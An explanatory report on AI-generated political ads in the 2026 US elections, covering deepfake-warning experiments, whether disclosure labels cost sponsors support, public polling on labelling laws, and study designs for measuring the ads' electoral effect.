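Giving viewers more reasons to doubt a deepfake may not help much. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested a fake video of a witness accusing someone of a crime, and found that undermining the witness's credibility did not make the warning work better. Hameleers and his colleagues showed some participants a point-by-point fact-check right after the deepfake. It made them even less likely to believe the video but did not repair the politician's reputation. Ager's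 campaign, which had the support of a newspaper fact-check, may have faced the same problem.

Warnings can also damage trust in real recordings. When Clark and Lewandowsky labeled the genuine confession a deepfake, the guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29. Even the general warning lowered the rating to 1.49, although it didn't convince people that the video was fake. The researchers advise against general warnings for that reason. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told Axios that constant vigilance is "tiring" and can lead people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

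### Whether a label costs the sponsor support

In 2024, Brennen and colleagues at New York University tested the kind of AI notices that state laws require. The notices had the strongest effects when the ad came from a candidate of the viewer's own party, Brennen said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Viewers already rated the other party's candidates low on appeal and trustworthiness, so a label could hardly lower those ratings further.

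Brennen thought that losing even a little appeal among loyal supporters could matter, although few of them will switch parties. He argued that ads rarely change which candidate people choose but can affect fundraising and turnout, and that campaigns make fundraising and turnout ads for their own side. The Brennan Center's *Generative AI Political Advertising* notes that most digital campaigning aims to mobilize supporters, and that recent research has raised doubts about how many voters campaigns persuade.

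The foundation of the consultants' own association also tested AI disclaimers by adding them to a mix of real and fake videos. Voters were significantly more distrustful of a video when it had a disclaimer, FiftyPlusOne reports. But this finding is only about trust in the video, and a voter can distrust an ad and still vote for its sponsor.

Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) polled 1,000 people in May 2026, and 44.7 percent said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI for materials such as websites, ads and canvassing scripts, including 23.8 percent who said "much less likely". Few of them would probably follow through. A Republican who dislikes AI, for example, would have to vote for Hochul or stay home to punish Blakeman for using it.

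Even a small penalty for labeling gives campaigns a reason to leave the label off. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) used AI detectors on websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. AI content rose over the period, and campaigns often did not disclose it. Candidates in states with AI election laws did not produce measurably less of it overall, though there was a modest difference in federal races.

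That finding is weak evidence of whether the laws work. Most of the laws cover only deceptive content, so a campaign could use AI for every email and still comply. Detectors also make mistakes, and the data don't cover television ads or the 2026 general election.

Consultants' ethical views may influence who discloses the use of AI. FiftyPlusOne reported that 20 percent of Republican consultants and 11 percent of Democratic consultants thought it ethical to make an ad entirely with AI without telling the public. With disclosure, the figures rose to 68 and 56 percent. But research by the consultants' association suggests that a label will make voters distrust the ad.

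### What the public wants the law to do

Voters may penalize labeled ads, but 85 percent of Americans favored requiring "labels or disclaimers on AI-generated political content" in a September 2026 national survey by Catawba College and YouGov, which Bitzer summarized. The same share favored making it illegal to distribute AI content that falsely shows a candidate or election official saying or doing something, and 81 percent wanted to hold social media platforms responsible for removing deceptive AI election content.

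Bitzer gives national totals without a party breakdown, but with support this high the parties can't be far apart. Republicans and independents who lean Republican make up roughly two-fifths of American adults. Even if everyone who didn't favor labels had been in that group, about 60 percent of it would still have favored them.

The survey is less clear on what kind of law people want. Taken literally, the ban would cover Lee's yoga ad, which shows Bichler in a pose she never struck. It would also cover the *South Park* cartoon if its cloned voices count as a false depiction. Respondents may have been thinking of convincing fakes, and might have answered differently if the question had mentioned satire.

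In Verasight's poll, which offered more choices on disclosure, 73.7 percent of respondents said campaigns should always have to disclose AI used to write, edit or generate messages. Another 8 percent would limit the requirement to misleading or deceptive content, roughly as New York's law does, and 9.9 percent would limit it to images, video and audio.

YouGov (2024) found that only 62 percent of 3,338 adults supported labeling "deceptive" AI content in political advertisements, but this doesn't establish that support for labels has since grown. A difference in wording or answer choices can easily move a result by many points.

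The largest share of respondents to the Catawba survey, 36 percent, said the federal government should be responsible for regulation. Technology companies came second with 18 percent. State governments, which have passed nearly all the existing laws on AI in political ads, got 11 percent.

Bitzer reports that 74 percent of people would be at least somewhat worried that a lifelike video of a candidate saying something controversial was fake. That caution would have protected them from the shutdown video of Ossoff, but it could also help a politician who really did say something terrible, because people might doubt a real video.

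### Why election results can't measure an ad's effect

Nobody knew before the election whether AI ads would affect the vote. Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Tuquero in June that their impact "remains to be seen". In September, Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that many candidates were using AI to improve their own image or make opponents look bad. He reported that it was unclear whether this would turn out voters.

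Collins, Blakeman, Lee and Balkcom all lost, but their losses don't show what effect the AI ads had, mainly because there is no comparison group. Measuring the salon ad's effect on Ossoff would require results from the same Georgia race without the ad. The ad also ran alongside many others from both sides, as well as news coverage and debates, and a vote total can't separate their effects.

The national mood also makes it harder to judge the ads' effect from election results. *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a poll of 3,915 likely voters in the last days of October, found Democrats leading the House vote by 53 percent to 44. Republicans had won the national House vote by almost three points in 2024. A swing of nearly 12 points would defeat many Republican candidates whatever ads they ran, and Republicans sponsored most of the AI-edited ads.

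Candidates who use AI also differ from those who don't. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that challengers' campaigns produced significantly more AI content than incumbents' did. Challengers usually lose, so AI users would have a poor record even if AI helped them a little. Lee, an incumbent, is an exception.

### What data would help

To measure what AI adds to the forklift ad, researchers could randomly assign Georgia voters to four groups. The first would see the original ad, the second the same narration with ordinary photographs of Ossoff, the third the original with a clear AI label, and the fourth an unrelated commercial. The difference between the first two groups would be the effect of the fake pictures, and comparing the first and third would show how much of that effect a label removes. Surveying the same people again a week later would show whether the effect lasts.

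Such a test can measure opinions fairly easily, but measuring votes is much harder. A simple experiment needs about 39,000 people in each of two equal groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference in vote choice, and about 1,600 in each for a five-point difference. One point can decide a close race, but most deepfake experiments are far too small to detect a one-point effect.

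Hameleers and his colleagues recommend tests during live campaigns, when voters see a fake alongside competing news coverage. A social media company could withhold an ad from a random group of users. Researchers could then use public voter records to check whether those users voted at a different rate from other users, though the records don't include whom they voted for.

Researchers could measure the effect of a television ad by comparing counties on either side of a border between media markets. Some counties in northwest Georgia, for example, get their local stations from Chattanooga, Tennessee. If a sponsor bought time in Atlanta but not in Chattanooga, neighboring counties with similar voters would have seen different ads. The method works only if the sponsor's other ads didn't follow the same pattern, and streaming has made the borders less sharp.

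Some of this evidence may already exist. Large campaigns and outside groups often test ads on panels of voters before they buy airtime, and a sponsor could easily have compared versions with and without AI pictures. But it would have little reason to publish the results, since they would show its opponents which fakes work.
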